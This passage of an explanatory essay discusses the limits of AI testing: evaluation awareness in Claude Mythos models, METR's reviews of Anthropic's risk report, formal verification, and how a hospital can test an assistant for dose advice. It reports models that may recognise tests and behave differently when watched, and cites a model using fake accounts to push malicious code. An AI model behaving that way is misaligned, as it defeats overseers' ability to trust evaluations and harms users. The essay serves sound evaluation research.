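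The drop from Mythos 5 to later Claude models may not reflect better alignment, meaning that the models act as intended, because the later models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in its reasoning in only 2 percent of runs but identified the test's purpose 45 percent of the time when asked afterwards, which shows how much a measurement of awareness depends on the method. Järviniemi and colleagues do not attribute the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic is more confident that its training helped, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as the main disagreement between the two.

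A rough calculation slightly favors Anthropic's explanation. If awareness always prevents an attack and the two models are otherwise identical, Mythos 5.1 would have to recognize about 99.5 percent of the runs as tests for awareness alone to lower the rate from 60 percent to 0.3 percent. That is possible, since a model can recognize a test without writing so in its reasoning, but it seems unlikely. Both explanations are probably partly right. To separate them, researchers would need to suppress the awareness during runs or use scenarios that the newer models can't tell from real work.

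The hospital can make its tests harder for the model to recognize by using real messages from last month's inbox, with names and other identifying details changed. Invented messages with tidy grammar and round-number doses may be easy to recognize as a test. Real messages also cover more of the model's actual use.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers know about these problems and don't rest their safety claims on test scores alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the report for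 security specialists, notes that the rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low".

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

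METR based its agreement on the models' limited capability. It accepted that they probably couldn't cause a catastrophe, but not that anyone had shown they wouldn't try. An argument based on limited capability gets weaker with each more capable model. It also depends on knowing what a model can do, which is hard to establish from failed attempts. In September, after four earlier incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no warning from its pre-release audits of misalignment this severe.

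The review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. METR had far more access in November, when it examined a different risk, that of AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers could check less of the evidence this time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors.

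Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature while there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. If a company reports good scores on alignment tests, outsiders will struggle to tell whether training improved the model's behavior or only taught it to do well on those tests. The hospital's database is easier to audit because a standard for encryption already exists and the database has no way to encrypt its files only during an audit.

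### What a proof covers

For some software, engineers can prove that a property holds for every input instead of testing a sample. For example, n² + n is even for every whole number n. Testing 3,000 numbers could not establish this, because the next one might be an exception. But n² + n equals n × (n + 1), and one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so their product is always even.

Formal verification applies this kind of reasoning to programs, with a computer checking each step. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* mentions cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems that people have verified this way, but adds that even experts find the work slow and error-prone. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years.

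AI is now greatly reducing the human effort that computer-checked proofs require. In February 2026, Theorem presented a verified translation of all 1,276 statements in the textbook *Logical Foundations* from one language for computer-checked proofs to another. AI did most of the work, and people spent about two person-days on it. Theorem estimates that the translation would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand.

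Suppose somebody proves that the program that reads the hospital's appointment files cannot crash with a memory error on any file up to a set size. If the mathematical description of the programming language it relies on is accurate, the proof rules out all such crashes on those files, whereas 3,000 clean tests would still allow a failure rate of one in a thousand. The proof doesn't cover longer files or show that the program reads the appointments correctly.

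A language model is also a program, but nobody can prove that it never advises on doses, partly because dose advice is hard to specify. A memory error has an exact definition, such as reading an address outside the space that the program reserved. Nobody has defined dose advice that exactly in terms of sequences of tokens. "Take another one if it still hurts" clearly counts, but two nurses could disagree about "some people find that a second tablet helps." The hospital could use a second model to decide what counts, but a proof would then show only that the second model never classifies the first model's output as dose advice.

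Size also makes language models hard to verify. Engineers verify an ordinary program one function at a time and combine the results, but a language model's weights don't divide into parts with separate jobs. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of small experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 internal units and a handful of numbers as input. A language model has billions of weights, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it could receive 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different messages of 200 tokens.

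Unless the software blocks unlikely tokens, even a perfect method of proof could not show that a model will never give dose advice. The standard calculation gives every token a probability above zero, so every possible draft has some chance of appearing. A proof would instead have to show that the probability of dose advice, averaged over the messages patients send, is below some limit. Nobody can describe mathematically what patients will send, so the hospital would have to sample its inbox, and the rule of three would again limit what it could conclude.

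The hospital could still commission a proof about the software around the model, for instance that the software never sends a draft without a nurse's approval. That property can be defined exactly and doesn't depend on what the model writes.

### A claim that tests can support

Tests can't show that the assistant complies, but they can support an entry like this one:

> Between December 1 and 4, 2026, the assistant gave dose advice in 0 of 3,000 drafts. The messages were a random sample of November's English-language questions about medication, each from a different patient. The model, identified by its provider's dated name, ran with version 14 of the system prompt, reasoning on and a temperature of 0.7. Two nurses checked the drafts against the written definition of dose advice. With 95 percent confidence, the rate of dose advice for such messages is at most 0.1 percent.

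Every part of the entry limits the claim. It gives dates because the provider may later change the serving software, and it specifies "in English" because the Somali messages are still untested. A comparison with an earlier version would also need to include the smallest drift that the test could have detected.

The hospital has one advantage over AISI because nurses read every draft before it goes out. The digital team can therefore count failures in a random sample of live drafts, where there is no test for the model to detect. At 300 medication messages a day, collecting 3,000 drafts would take ten days. The count would come too late to stop those drafts from reaching the nurses, and it would cover only the messages patients sent in those ten days. Those might not include a frightened parent's message about swallowed tablets, so the team would still need to write a test for that case.
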